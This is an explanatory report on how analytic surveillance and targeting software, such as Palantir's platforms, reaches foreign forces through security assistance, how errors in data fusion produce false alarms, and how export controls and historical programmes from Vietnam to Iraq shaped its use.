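# How surveillance and targeting software spreads through security assistance, and how it is controlled

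## What the software does and how it reaches foreign forces

Analytic software for soldiers and police combines and searches data to find, rank or predict people, places and events. A detective can use it to connect a phone number with a car and an address. A targeting officer can use it to pick out vehicles in satellite images and propose some of them for attack. Many forces get this software from another state, often as security assistance. Security assistance is equipment, training, money or services that one state provides to another's military, police or intelligence bodies, including through arms sales that governments run themselves. States have supplied analytic software this way since at least the US advisory programmes of the 1960s. In November 2026 Poland bought the Maven Smart System, command software from the US company Palantir that combines battlefield data and manages targets.

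Supplier governments present security assistance as a way to strengthen their partners. Privacy International, a campaign group, argues that it "is spreading and intensifying surveillance around the world", with too little transparency and oversight. Judging either view requires knowing what the software does with data and how much control a supplier keeps after handing over the software.

### How a fusion platform works

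Most of these products are fusion platforms, which merge records from separate sources into one searchable view. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), a paper on military intelligence systems, describes how Palantir's MetaConstellation combines data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ship-tracking signals and social media posts. Police platforms take in more personal material. In *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court described laws in those two states that let police link previously unconnected databases and search across them. Police in Hesse used this power thousands of times a year through a platform named hessenDATA.

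Intake also converts every source into a common form. A row in a vehicle register becomes an object (a car) with properties (plate, colour, owner), and the platform stores the relationships between objects. The State Department's *Brand Name Justification* for buying only from Palantir lists the ability to "define objects and relationships" across data sets among the reasons. The department uses the product for its own administration.

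The next step is entity resolution, which means deciding that records in different databases refer to the same person, vehicle or place. This is easy when every database carries a unique identifier, such as a birth number. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020) defines a unique identifier as an attribute that two records share exactly when they refer to the same entity. Without one, the program compares names, dates, phone numbers and addresses, gives each pair of records a similarity score, and merges the pairs that score above a cut-off. Some merges will be wrong, so Palantir's platform keeps the separate history of each merged object, according to Palantir's *Object resolution basics*, so that users can split the objects again if they notice an error.

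Link analysis then maps connections between people, phones, places and events to find networks. When several records have been merged into one person, that person is linked to every call, trip and contact in those records, so a wrong merge also affects the people around them. The German court said that software can also fill gaps in what police know about someone with "algorithmic assumptions about relationships and connections", and that the result can come close to a full profile.

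The software scores results to rank them. A simple system adds points for suspicious features, while a more complex one uses a statistical model to estimate a probability. Military products also rank by importance. In Palantir's data model for defence customers, *Target Priority* is a number for the relative priority of engaging a given type of target. A high number means that commanders want that type of target hit early, but it is not evidence that the object on the screen belongs to that type.

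A high score, or a rule that a user has set, can trigger an alert. Police usually get a name to look into. Armies can go on to target nomination, which means proposing a person or object for attack before anyone approves it. Palantir's *Create Target*, a page of instructions for programmers, lists the default stages of a target board as identified, prioritised, in coordination, in execution and complete. The page's sample entry, which does not record a real strike, is labelled "AI_AUTO_DETECTION" and includes a language model prompt and a stated reason, unusual heat signatures. The block that holds this reasoning is optional, so a unit can put a target on the board without it.

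Human review comes last, and its quality depends heavily on the customer. Palantir's *Target Workbench* (2023), a sales brochure, advertises approval steps for sensitive targets, a log of every change, links to no-strike lists and a shorter total time to a decision. Customers configure the stages and approvals themselves, so two armies with the same program can review targets very differently. *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026) describes a more cautious design. Analysts at Britain's National Crime Agency wanted automated help in connecting offences, but they also asked to see how the tool reached its predictions and to keep the final decision. The developers included a table of behaviours across the compared crimes that does not depend on the AI's predictions, so analysts can check the predictions against it.

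### A worked example: one wrong merge, then many false alarms

An invented case shows how an error moves through these steps. Police in a country of one million adults are looking for 100 members of an armed group. They have connected three databases, each with a record under the name Varga.

| Database | Name | Birth year | Phone | Address | Points for suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle register | Tomas Varga | 1979 | none | 12 Mill Road | 20 (car often near an arms depot) |
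| Phone subscribers | T. Varga | none | ends 206 | none | 40 (calls to a number on a watchlist) |
| Checkpoint log | Tomas Varga | 1991 | ends 206 | none | 25 (two stops near recent attacks) |

The records belong to two men. The older one is a teacher whose drive home passes the depot, and the younger one owns the phone. The program finds the same number in the phone and checkpoint records and correctly merges them. It also wrongly merges the vehicle record with the phone record, because the names fit and the phone record has no birth year or address that could conflict. All three records are now listed under one person, although the program has never compared the two birth years, 1979 and 1991.

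The police receive an alert for anyone with 70 points or more. Separately, the teacher has 20 points and the younger man has 65, so neither would trigger an alert, but the merged Varga file has 85. Its only address is the teacher's, taken from the vehicle register, so the patrol goes to his house.

Engineers at Walmart measured this kind of failure in *Entity Resolution in Practice* (Pavani, Aluri and colleagues, 2026). In their example, a sushi restaurant has branches in Portland and Seattle, and a record containing only the restaurant's name matches both, which joins the two branches into one. They tested several ways of grouping matches on six public datasets. On the largest, with five million records, letting matches chain together like this cut the F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) from 0.667 to 0.002. But chaining raised F1 from 0.321 to 0.885 on a set of bibliographic records,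 where the underlying matches were very precise.

The proposed remedy is to compare the members of two groups directly before joining the groups, and to refuse the merge if any of them conflict. On the five-million-record dataset, this kept F1 at 0.667. In the Varga case, it would have compared the two birth years and stopped the merge. A plain rule against matching records with conflicting birth years would have failed, because the record that links the other two has no birth year. The tests used data on subjects such as restaurants and songs, so the figures do not carry over to police files. But the errors came from records with few completed fields, and they would probably occur in police files too, since a checkpoint log or a wartime registry is likely to contain many such records.

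Perfect merging would still leave a larger problem, which is that the people sought are rare. Suppose the score flags 90% of the group's members and only 1% of everyone else. It flags 90 of the 100 members and 9,999 of the 999,900 other adults. Of the 10,089 alerts, 90 are correct, or about one in 112. The general formula is:

share of alerts that are correct = (h × p) / (h × p + f × (1 − p))

Here h is the share of sought people whom the system flags (0.9), f is the share of other people whom it flags (0.01), and p is the share of sought people in the population (0.0001). Because p is so small, improving h has little effect on the share of correct alerts. Flagging all 100 members would increase that share from 0.9% to 1.0%. Cutting f to 0.1% would increase it to 8.3%, but the usual way to cut f is to raise the threshold, which makes the system miss more members.

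Reviewers have to check the rest. At 20 minutes per alert, the list would take one analyst 3,363 hours, or 84 forty-hour weeks. A force without enough analysts will skim the list or act on it without checking.

A much larger share of alerts is correct if other evidence has already narrowed the search. Among 1,000 people of whom 100 are members, the same software with the same error rates gives 90 correct alerts and 9 false ones, so 91% are correct. Accuracy is therefore a reason, in addition to privacy, to restrict whose data police may search. The German court objected that the Hesse and Hamburg laws did not distinguish between people whom police had grounds to suspect and everyone else. It warned that the analysis could lead police to treat innocent people as suspects, and it held the provisions unconstitutional.

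### The channels

Software like this reaches foreign forces by several routes, and the route largely determines which office reviews the transfer and keeps the file.

Under Foreign Military Sales, the US government itself sells defence items to other governments. The programme provided around $118 billion of articles and services in fiscal year 2024, according to *Technology Release and Foreign Disclosure* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. That total includes fighter jets and helmets, so it doesn't show how much software was sold. When a foreign government sends a request, the military department that owns the technology checks whether an existing policy or precedent allows its release. If neither does, specialised reviewers may have to decide. One refusal blocks the request, though officials often try to rework it. GAO lists specialised reviews for technologies including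 stealth, communications security, night vision, satellite positioning and missiles. It doesn't list a separate review for analytic software, although a platform that comes with classified information could need a separate exception.

In a direct commercial sale, the company sells directly to the foreign buyer, under an export licence where the rules require one. Britain's defence ministry has bought from Palantir in this way. *The Datafication of War* (Croft, 2025), a briefing for the campaign group Drone Wars UK, puts the company's largest contract with the ministry, a data analytics deal awarded without competition, at up to £240 million over four years. Croft adds that national security exemptions keep most details of such contracts from the public. Commercial sales are generally hard to follow from outside government for this reason.

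Other forces pay nothing for the equipment and training they receive from the US Defense Department under its partner-capacity programmes. Aid to police, customs and immigration services works in a similar way but usually comes from other budgets, such as those of foreign ministries or the European Union. Donors and UN bodies also give governments software that they have paid for or built, such as the UN's goTravel system for airline passenger data.

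The supplier can also let a partner log in to its own system. The clearest case is SeaVision, a US website for tracking ships. The United States created it in 2012 and offers it free in more than 100 countries, according to *Technology Offers Cure for Sea Blindness* (2025), an article in ADF, a magazine that US Africa Command publishes. A user needs little more than an internet connection. The routes overlap here, since the U.S. Navy funds access for African partners as capacity building and teaches their staff to distinguish normal from abnormal behaviour at sea. One participant came from the Kenya Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency, so the users of a shared system can extend beyond navies and coast guards.

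### A copy, a service or a method

Whatever the route, the supplier provides a copy of the software, access to a hosted service, training in a method, or some combination of these. SeaVision combines a hosted service with training. Each of the three forms leaves different evidence for a regulator.

A copy is a program that the recipient installs on its own machines. It leaves the best paper trail, with a product, a buyer, a delivery and often a licence or a government sales file. An inspector can also ask to see the server. But a copy is harder to track than a rifle, because the recipient can duplicate it without anything going missing from the original server. The file also goes out of date as the product changes, and an update can add a new function. One official told GAO that over 70% of release cases continue existing sales, for instance by updating technology that the partner already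 has, and that these are approved on that basis.

A hosted service runs on servers that the supplier or a cloud company controls, and the customer uses it remotely, so the software may never cross a border. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) that a foreign user who runs a program in the cloud without downloading it receives no export of software, and that there is no basis for a licence requirement even when the user is a government. The opinion dealt with encryption software on a server in the United States, and it applies to the rules for civilian and dual-use items (products with both civilian and military or security uses). Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) points out that such opinions are specific to their facts.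 But the 2014 opinion let the online software industry grow without treating each customer interaction as a possible export.

In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access by foreign persons. In March the bill was waiting in a Senate committee. BIS has since used its existing powers to issue a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Because the rule concerns computing power, it does not cover a police force in a friendly country that logs in to an American analytics service.

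The supplier therefore holds most of the evidence of a hosted service, in account lists, access logs and billing records. This is better than a licence file in one respect, because logs can show who searched for whom and the supplier can close an account. But a regulator can see these records only with a legal power or a contract term that gives it access, and the supplier has a commercial interest in keeping its customer.

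A method is the hardest of the three to trace, because a course leaves only a contract, a timetable and perhaps a list of names. The method may be a way of building a network chart from arrest reports or of scoring villages by risk. Officers who have learned it can apply it with other software or on paper and teach it to others, and the supplier cannot take it back. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the US rules for military exports, control some teaching as a "defense service", including training foreign units and forces and helping with the use of defence articles (eCFR, *Defense service*). A supplier needs no separate agreement to teach the basic operation of an item to a recipient who lawfully received it, according to CustomsMobile's *Exemptions for training and military service*, a reprint of the rules. The State Department (2024) published the results of a review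 that looked for help from Americans that gives a critical military or intelligence advantage but that the ITAR did not yet control.

Two kinds of rule apply to these transfers, export licensing beforehand and end-use monitoring afterwards. The State Department licenses military items under the ITAR, and the Commerce Department licenses civilian and dual-use items under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Officials consider what the item is for and who will use it. Foreign Military Sales go through the release review instead. End-use monitoring checks whether the recipient keeps its promises. The Defense Department monitors government-to-government transfers through Golden Sentry. Recipients give assurances on use, retransfer and protection before delivery, according to *Golden Sentry End Use Monitoring*, a page by DSCA, which runs the programme. The State Department monitors licensed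 commercial exports through Blue Lantern. Both programmes cover defence articles and services, so they don't cover analytic software that leaves the country as a dual-use item or with no licence at all. Neither kind of rule was designed around the choices that produced the false alarms above, since the recipient picks the databases, the threshold and the number of reviewers after the software arrives.

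## Computerised counterinsurgency and police aid, 1960s to 1980s

During the Vietnam War the United States used computers to rank thousands of settlements and to list tens of thousands of suspects. It shared both projects with the South Vietnamese government, which it was also arming and advising. In October 1966 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara asked the CIA for a computerised way to measure progress in the countryside. Advisers were sending in narrative reports, some hundreds of pages long, that few commanders read. Belcher recounts in *Sensing, Territory, Population*, an archival history, that a three-person team designed the replacement, the Hamlet Evaluation System, in two weeks.

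### Rating the hamlets

South Vietnam had more than 11,000 hamlets, small settlements that together made up its villages. Each month the senior US adviser in every district had to rate each hamlet there, usually with help from Vietnamese officials. The worksheet had 18 indicators in six categories:

- Viet Cong (communist insurgent) military activity
- Viet Cong political activity
- the strength of friendly forces
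- local administration
- health, education and welfare
- economic development

The adviser graded each indicator from E (worst) to A (best), using written descriptions of each grade. For economic programmes, E meant that none had started and A meant that most were well advanced and had popular support.

Provincial advisers passed the worksheets to Saigon, where clerks punched one card per hamlet. A hamlet's overall grade was the average of its 18 indicators, with A counting as 5 and E as 1. This could hide poor security, since a hamlet with a D on all nine security indicators and a B on the other nine would average 3, or C, the same as a hamlet with a C on everything. The computer also printed maps with a letter at each hamlet's coordinates, using software from Howard Fisher's laboratory at Harvard.

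The designers hoped that a standard form would limit the effects of American prejudice against the Vietnamese and of pressure on advisers to report success. Belcher objects that using the form trained advisers to notice only what it covered. Most advisers also depended on Vietnamese officials and interpreters for information.

In 1967 the Army commissioned a field test from a research contractor, the Simulmatics Corporation. *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (Pool, Fowler and colleagues, 1968) reports the results. The team questioned advisers in 40 districts, and Saigon students separately interviewed 543 villagers and 66 hamlet officials in 106 hamlets. They did not visit the least secure hamlets. The researchers turned the interviews into ratings and compared them with the advisers' ratings using a correlation coefficient, where 1 means the two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly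 and 0 means they have no relationship.

| Advisers' ratings compared with | Overall | Security only | Development only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamlet chiefs | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| The researchers' own ratings | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| Villagers | 0.07 | not measured | not measured |

The advisers' ratings were within one letter grade of the villagers' in 69% of hamlets, but chance alone would have produced 67%. Even the better agreement on security may overstate the system's accuracy, since 18 of the 40 advisers named village and hamlet chiefs among their sources. Many advisers also had too many hamlets to rate. Six had 80 or more, and only one of them visited at least 80% of the hamlets assigned.

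Pool and colleagues still recommended keeping the system. They judged it reasonably reliable for security trends and sound for reporting on the country and its districts, but warned against relying on single indicators for single hamlets. They also found no sign that advisers raised their ratings as their tours went on. However, David Donovan, a former adviser, later wrote in a memoir that advisers inflated their scores.

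### The 1970 revision and the bombing

The military then paid a consulting firm for a less subjective version, which ran as a pilot in 1969 and gave planners scores from 1970. Advisers answered 169 questions about security, politics and the economy, some monthly and some quarterly, and a computer assigned the grades, which advisers had previously chosen themselves. Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, reconstructed this method from uncatalogued documents and old computer tapes.

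Most of the questions fed into 19 submodels, each covering one topic. Every submodel began by giving a hamlet an equal chance, 20%, of belonging to each of five classes from A to E. It then applied Bayes's rule, which updates a probability when new evidence arrives:

probability of a class after an answer = (probability before × chance of that answer in that class) / (the same product added up over all five classes)

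The table shows an example with two invented questions and invented probabilities. In it, the adviser reports that armed insurgents entered the hamlet last month and that the hamlet chief sleeps there at night.

| Class | Points | Start | Chance of "insurgents entered" | After first answer | Chance of "chief sleeps there" | After second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 20% | 5% | 3.1% | 90% | 9.1% |
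| B | 4 | 20% | 10% | 6.3% | 80% | 16.2% |
| C | 3 | 20% | 25% | 15.6% | 60% | 30.3% |
| D | 2 | 20% | 50% | 31.3% | 30% | 30.3% |
| E | 1 | 20% | 70% | 43.8% | 10% | 14.1% |

The computer multiplied each probability by the class's points and added the results. After the first answer the score is 1.94, which rounds to 2, a D. The second answer raises it to 2.76, which rounds to 3, a C. The program then used fixed rules to combine the rounded submodel scores, two or three at a time, until one letter remained. It averaged pairs of scores and rounded down, so an A and a B made a B.

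The chances in the real tables came from a survey of military officers, whose estimates varied widely. The designers dropped the most extreme estimates and averaged the rest. The result still rested on officers' opinions, although it looked more objective than an adviser's letter grade. Advisers and their Vietnamese counterparts still collected the answers.

Air planners used the final letter grade. A declassified Air Force history lists hamlet security among the factors in allocating weekly preplanned missions, along with enemy movements, the position of friendly forces and regional goals. Dell and Querubin measured the grade's effect by comparing hamlets just below a rounding threshold with hamlets just above it. The two groups were nearly identical, but one received a worse grade. In the next quarter, the share of months with air or artillery strikes near inhabited areas was 5.4 percentage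 points higher for the lower-graded hamlets, against an average of 28%. Grades from the 1969 pilot, which planners never received, had no such effect.

The extra bombing strengthened the insurgents. Going from no strikes to the average level made a village 27 percentage points more likely to have a Viet Cong guerrilla squad, against an average of 38%, and made the local government 25 points less likely to collect taxes. Worse security then lowered the hamlet's next score, which made more bombing likely. The estimates come from places that planners bombed because of a marginal grade, and Dell and Querubin point out that planners with detailed intelligence on a target would have struck it regardless of its grade. Much of the outcome data comes from the same questionnaires, but military records and opinion surveys show similar patterns.

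Human approval was a weak check on these strikes. The rules called for a South Vietnamese official to approve attacks on villages thought to support the insurgents, but only "whenever possible". The historian Nick Turse found that some officials gave blanket permission for their region.

### The Phoenix files

The Phoenix programme applied similar record-keeping to named people. It targeted the Viet Cong's civilian organisers, such as tax collectors, recruiters and propagandists, whom US officials called the Viet Cong infrastructure. According to HistoryNet, the programme grew out of a 1967 intelligence-sharing scheme, and President Nguyen Van Thieu formalised South Vietnam's part in it by decree that December. Many of the people it sought used aliases and carried real or forged government identity papers, which made it hard to tell which records referred to the same person.

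US advisers and South Vietnamese officials pooled their reports in province and district centres. The centres kept lists of communist offenders and sometimes maps of hamlets with the occupants' names and photographs (Douglass 2015, *Understanding Civil War Violence through Military Intelligence*). Army units and village chiefs often kept their own files. In January 1969 the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency began a project to merge this material into a national database. Staff at the centres copied dossiers onto standard forms, and South Vietnam's National Police Command transferred the data to punch cards and then to magnetic tape on an IBM mainframe.

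An analyst with both the police file and the hamlet ratings could also connect them to look up the security rating of a suspect's home area. The US National Archives received hamlet location files, with codes, ratings and map coordinates, as part of the police database's records.

Douglass analysed the surviving copy of the database, which covers July 1970 to December 1972 and holds up to 45 facts on each of 73,712 suspects. Clerks had entered 48,074 of them (65%) only after they had defected or been killed or captured. The other 25,638 suspects formed a wanted list, and only 1,682 of them (6.6%) were later marked as killed, captured or defected. The database therefore mainly recorded results, and most of the people the programme caught had not been on its wanted list.

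One defector's record shows how names accumulated. He was not on any blacklist when he gave himself up in March 1971, but clerks added him four days later. His interrogation that July produced a 30-page report with the names and details of 52 other people.

Officials called all three outcomes "neutralisation" and judged the programme's success by the total. Robert Komer, who ran the US pacification effort, set quotas for all 242 districts, according to notes on a Montclair State University site that summarise Thomas Powers's 1979 book *The Man Who Kept the Secrets*. According to the same notes, units killed indiscriminately and labelled all the dead Viet Cong infrastructure. Vietnam Veterans Against the War, a campaign group, makes the same charge about monthly quotas and says that many suspects bribed their way free.

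The records are consistent with that account but do not prove it. Slightly more than half of the neutralised people in Douglass's data had been unknown to the security forces beforehand, and about half held low-level voluntary or support positions. Padding would produce this pattern, but so would raids that happened to catch minor members. In a December 1968 memo, CIA officials reported 11,066 neutralisations in ten months but could not tell whether the figure reflected the enemy's real losses, partly because they did not know what had eventually happened to the people arrested.

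The programme's defenders said its purpose was to gather information. A US adviser quoted in *CIA's Phoenix Program Flies Again* (2009) said that "you can't get information out of a dead man". The CIA's *Phung Hoang/Phoenix Program in Vietnam*, another internal memo, put the 1968 total at about 15,000 people, of whom 72% were captured, 13% defected and 15% were killed. In Douglass's later data, 31% were killed, about twice the memo's share, but captures were still the largest group at 45%. He concludes that Phoenix was not mainly an assassination programme.

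Detaining a suspect was supposed to require three witnesses, but the authorities could hold people for up to two years without trial and often tortured them, according to Readex, a publisher of historical archives. RAND's *The Phoenix Program and Contemporary Counterinsurgency* concludes that the programme helped the war effort in South Vietnam but did the United States substantial political harm.

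The files also misled later researchers. A suspect counted as "confirmed" if three sources or one irrefutable source had identified them. When archivists or engineers converted the tapes to a modern format, the blank "confirmed" field in all 48,074 after-the-fact records became "No". A 2007 study by Stathis Kalyvas and Matthew Kocher found that confirmed suspects were much less likely to be neutralised than unconfirmed ones. Douglass traced that finding to the conversion error.

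South Vietnam's police ended up with much of the system, including the centres, the coding rules, the training and the national file. The programme collapsed in 1972 during North Vietnam's offensive.

### The Office of Public Safety

American police aid to South Vietnam began before Phoenix. In the 1950s Michigan State University ran an advisory mission there under a US government contract. Its experts helped install a new fingerprint section at the Vietnamese Bureau of Investigation, according to the caption of the Vietnam Center and Sam Johnson Vietnam Archive's *A photograph of the Saigon Municipal Police*. Adkins and Sen's *Survey of the National Records System of the Police and Security Services* assessed the country's police files for the same mission.

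In 1962 the Kennedy administration brought police aid together in the Office of Public Safety, part of the US Agency for International Development (AID). By 1968 the United States was spending $60 million a year on training police in 34 countries, mostly through this office, according to a Senate statement in the Congressional Record. The office ran an academy for foreign officers in Washington and sent advisers, vehicles, radios and weapons abroad. Its advisers set up fingerprint files, identity card schemes and radio networks, which let police headquarters find records and send patrols quickly.

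The advisers presented this as a humane alternative to military force. They argued that a competent police force could find subversives early and control a crowd without shooting into it, and so spare a country both an insurgency and an army crackdown. The historian Stuart Schrader takes these arguments seriously in *Badges Without Borders* (2019) but contends that the programme strengthened police forces against political opposition. He also traces how its officials and methods returned to influence policing in the United States.

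In Guatemala, US aid helped to pay for a telecommunications centre that connected the police with the army and the presidency. Declassified US documents show that John Longan, a public safety adviser who arrived in late 1965, helped the security services to plan coordinated raids and a secret operations room in the presidential palace. In March 1966 Guatemalan forces seized about 30 members of the left-wing opposition, tortured and killed them, and hid the bodies. The radios and the shared room were ordinary police equipment, and they helped several agencies to act together against a list of people.

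### Section 660 and its exceptions

By the early 1970s the office faced accusations that it ignored torture and summary executions by the forces it trained. Congress restricted foreign aid money for police training in 1973 and tightened the restriction in December 1974 by adding section 660 to the Foreign Assistance Act. From July 1975 the section barred using money under the act "to provide training or advice, or provide any financial support" for foreign police, prisons or other law enforcement forces. The law also closed AID's public safety programme.

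Exceptions followed, including for narcotics control and counterterrorism. GAO's *Foreign Aid* (1992) counted 125 countries whose police received US training or assistance in fiscal year 1990, at a cost of at least $117 million. That was nearly four times as many countries as in 1968. Known spending was lower in real terms, since the $60 million spent in 1968 was worth roughly $225 million in 1990 prices. But GAO could not establish the total, because some agencies kept no figures. As a result of Section 660, many smaller programmes in different agencies had replaced a single office with one budget that Congress could examine.

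### The first crime-control licences

Section 660 covered only money spent under the Foreign Assistance Act, so a police force with its own budget could still buy American equipment directly from the manufacturer. Congress partly closed this gap in 1978 by amending section 502B of the same act to bar export licences for "crime control and detection instruments and equipment" to governments with a consistent pattern of gross human rights violations, unless the president certified that extraordinary circumstances justified them. The Export Administration Act of 1979 then required a licence to export such equipment to most countries, but exempted NATO members, Japan, Australia and New Zealand. Today's crime-control list, and the limits on sales to Chinese police after 1989, derive from these laws.

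General-purpose computers fitted badly into this scheme, as a dispute over South Africa showed. The apartheid government kept central registers that classified people by race and used them to decide where people could live and work. IBM supplied computers for the register of white, Coloured and Asian people, and the British company ICL supplied them for the register of Black South Africans. In February 1978, after a UN arms embargo, the US Commerce Department banned exports to South Africa's military and police. But civilian ministries, which ran much of the apartheid system, could still apply to buy American computers.

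Church groups and other campaigners argued that a computer in the interior ministry did as much to enforce apartheid as one in a police station. Suppliers replied that they were selling ordinary office machines and could not control what customers did with them. President Reagan's executive order of September 1985 moved towards the campaigners' position by banning the sale of computers, software and servicing to the police, the military, the prisons and any agency that enforced apartheid. Congress included a similar ban in the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act of 1986.

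## Iraq and Afghanistan: network targeting, biometrics and Palantir, 2001 to 2021

After 11 September 2001, US forces again built files on suspected insurgents in foreign wars, this time with mobile phone records, fingerprints and live video. Most people in the Phoenix database were added after they had been killed or captured, but special operations forces in Iraq wanted their files to lead to the next capture, so they organised raids around collecting information.

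### The targeting cycle

The method was called find, fix, finish, exploit, analyse. General Stanley McChrystal, who led the Joint Special Operations Command, developed it with his intelligence director, Michael Flynn. Finding starts from a lead, such as an informant's tip or a phone number. Fixing means establishing exactly where the person is at a given time, and finishing means capturing or killing them. The raiding party then exploits the site by collecting documents, phones and computers and questioning detainees. Analysts turn that material into leads for the next raid.

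*Employing ISR* (Flynn, Juergens and Cantrell, 2008), an insider account of the method, calls exploitation and analysis the main effort and usually prefers capture to killing, because a detainee can answer questions. It also explains why a single source was rarely enough. A phone intercept could locate a target without showing who held the phone, video could follow a car without identifying the driver, and an informant might know what someone planned but not where to find them.

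Surveillance aircraft connected these sources. Their cameras' view was too narrow to search a whole city, so intelligence staff first needed a lead to point them at. Crews then watched a house or followed a vehicle and logged every place and person the target visited. This was a form of link analysis that used the aircraft's observations as records. Flynn and colleagues recommend keeping three aircraft on a set of targets around the clock, even if other units have to go without. Finding Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq, took more than 600 hours of surveillance. An airstrike killed him in 2006.

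Fingerprints and iris scans helped identify people. A print from a bomb fragment could match one that soldiers had taken at a checkpoint years earlier. Special operators sent such data to a central cell, which could share it with the CIA and the FBI, according to TWZ's *"Identity Intel Ops" Turn US Special Operators Into Combat Detectives*. Conventional units also adopted the targeting cycle, in a version with an added step for sharing the results, as an article in Small Wars Journal explains.

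### Errors and effects

The political scientist Jon Lindsay saw a weaker version of the cycle as a naval reservist with a special operations task force in Anbar province, western Iraq, in 2007 and 2008. The force carried out more than 200 raids in six months and detained over 300 people. *Target Practice* (Lindsay, 2017) reports that the force could not say how often it caught the person it was looking for. The spreadsheet that tracked missions had no field for the target's name.

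Many of the errors began in the records. Staff spelled the same Iraqi name in several ways, which complicated searches. Before passing on sensitive intelligence, they removed details of where it came from, so readers could not judge the source. One analyst entered sheep as "persons" to track the animals a shepherd used to smuggle weapons. On network charts, a line marked only "associated", or a pattern of calls without any context, could make a delivery boy look like a conspirator. The shared server held over a million files, and staff added an average of 526 a day, half of them duplicates.

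The force also had little reason to correct these errors. Navy SEALs, who had the highest status in the unit, wanted targets to raid, and the lower-status analysts who supplied them seldom raised doubts. Commanders turned down missions mainly because of the risk to American troops or of the embarrassment of finding nobody there, and much less often because the intelligence was poor. Interrogators who learned nothing from a detainee faced complaints that they had failed to break him, since the alternative explanation was that the SEALs had seized an innocent man.

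Lindsay is one observer of one unit of about 400 people, and his job was to promote work with local tribes over raids. McChrystal's command had more resources and took trained interrogators on its raids, but its units also made serious identity errors. In September 2010 an airstrike on an election convoy in Takhar, northern Afghanistan, killed ten people, including a campaigner named Zabet Amanullah. US intelligence had tracked his phone because it believed "Zabet Amanullah" was an alias of a Taliban commander. The Afghanistan Analysts Network, a research group, found that they were two different men. As in the Varga example, the mistake was to merge two people into one. Days of careful surveillance could not expose it because every observation of the campaigner went into the commander's file.

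McChrystal's command killed or captured as many as 12,000 alleged insurgents in Iraq between 2003 and 2008, according to a figure Lindsay cites, and perhaps a third of them died. Many writers credit the command with crippling the Sunni insurgency. In Anbar, however, violence fell sharply after tribal leaders turned against al-Qaeda and asked US forces for help, and local vigilantes killed many of its members. Additional American troops also arrived in 2007. Because the raids, the tribal revolt and the troop increase overlapped so closely, the national trend in attacks cannot separate their effects.

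Political scientists have used the US military's declassified incident reports to test narrower questions. Luke Condra and Jacob Shapiro compared weekly violence across Iraqi districts and found that insurgent attacks rose after coalition forces killed civilians, except in religiously mixed areas, and fell after insurgents killed civilians, except in Sunni areas. Shapiro and Nils Weidmann found that attacks fell where the mobile network expanded, which they attribute to phones making it easier for residents to inform on insurgents and for the military to listen in. Jason Lyall found that airstrikes in Afghanistan were followed by more insurgent attacks, whether or not they killed civilians. None of these studies measures the targeting cycle itself, but together they support the claim that phone data helped the military and give reason to doubt that a strike on the right person reduces violence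 by itself.

### Palantir and the Army's own system

Analysts needed software to connect all these records. Palantir began in 2003 with money from its founders and, as Croft notes, about $2 million from the CIA's investment arm, In-Q-Tel. One of the founders, Peter Thiel, had co-founded PayPal, where staff used software to spot networks of fraudsters. Palantir's engineers applied a similar idea to terrorism and adjusted the product with CIA analysts over several years.

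The Army already had its own system, the Distributed Common Ground System-Army, on which it spent billions of dollars. It was meant to connect the Army's sensors and intelligence databases, while Palantir's product focused on searching and mapping the records. Some units in Afghanistan found the Army's system slow and hard to use. In July 2010 Flynn, by then the senior US intelligence officer in Afghanistan, formally asked the Pentagon for a better analysis tool. Marines, special operations forces and several Army brigades obtained Palantir, often through urgent requests that bypassed the Army's main programme.

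Army testers examined both products in 2012. In April they reported that 96% of the Palantir users they surveyed considered it effective, and they recommended installing more of it. Army officials withdrew the report and issued a replacement without the recommendation, which prompted complaints in Congress. In August the testers judged the Army's own system "effective with significant limitations, not suitable, and not survivable", the last two terms meaning that it was unreliable and open to cyberattack. Its servers needed restarting about every five and a half hours during the tests.

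These results are good evidence that soldiers preferred Palantir, but not that it helped them identify the right people, because users could not report a wrong merge they had never noticed. Army officials also argued that Palantir did only part of the larger system's work and made it difficult to share data with other programs.

In 2016 the Army planned to hire a contractor to develop the next version of its system from scratch. Palantir sued in June, and in October the US Court of Federal Claims ruled that the Army had broken a 1994 law by not properly considering whether a commercial product could meet its needs. An appeals court upheld the ruling in 2018. Neither court ruled on which product was better. The Army then held a competition between Palantir and the defence company Raytheon, and in March 2019 it chose Palantir for a contract worth up to $876 million.

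### Databases for Iraqi and Afghan forces

US forces shared these methods with Iraqi troops. Lindsay's task force had to take at least two Iraqis for every American on a raid, a rule meant to push the SEALs towards training their partners. But when headquarters questioned the intelligence behind a target, a unit could answer that the raid would build the Iraqis' confidence. The Iraqi troops therefore practised the raid itself, the part of the cycle the task force did best.

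The equipment that came with biometric records lasted longer. After the battle for Fallujah in late 2004, Marines took fingerprints and iris scans from returning residents and issued them identity cards. The United States also helped Iraq's Interior Ministry set up a fingerprint system, partly to screen police recruits. Police units were taking part in sectarian killings at the time, and in 2007 rights groups warned Defense Secretary Robert Gates that the records could help the killers. Lieutenant Colonel John Velliquette, who managed biometrics for US forces in Iraq, told *Wired* that the database would become "a hit list" in the wrong hands. When US troops left in 2011, the US military kept its own records on about three million Iraqis.

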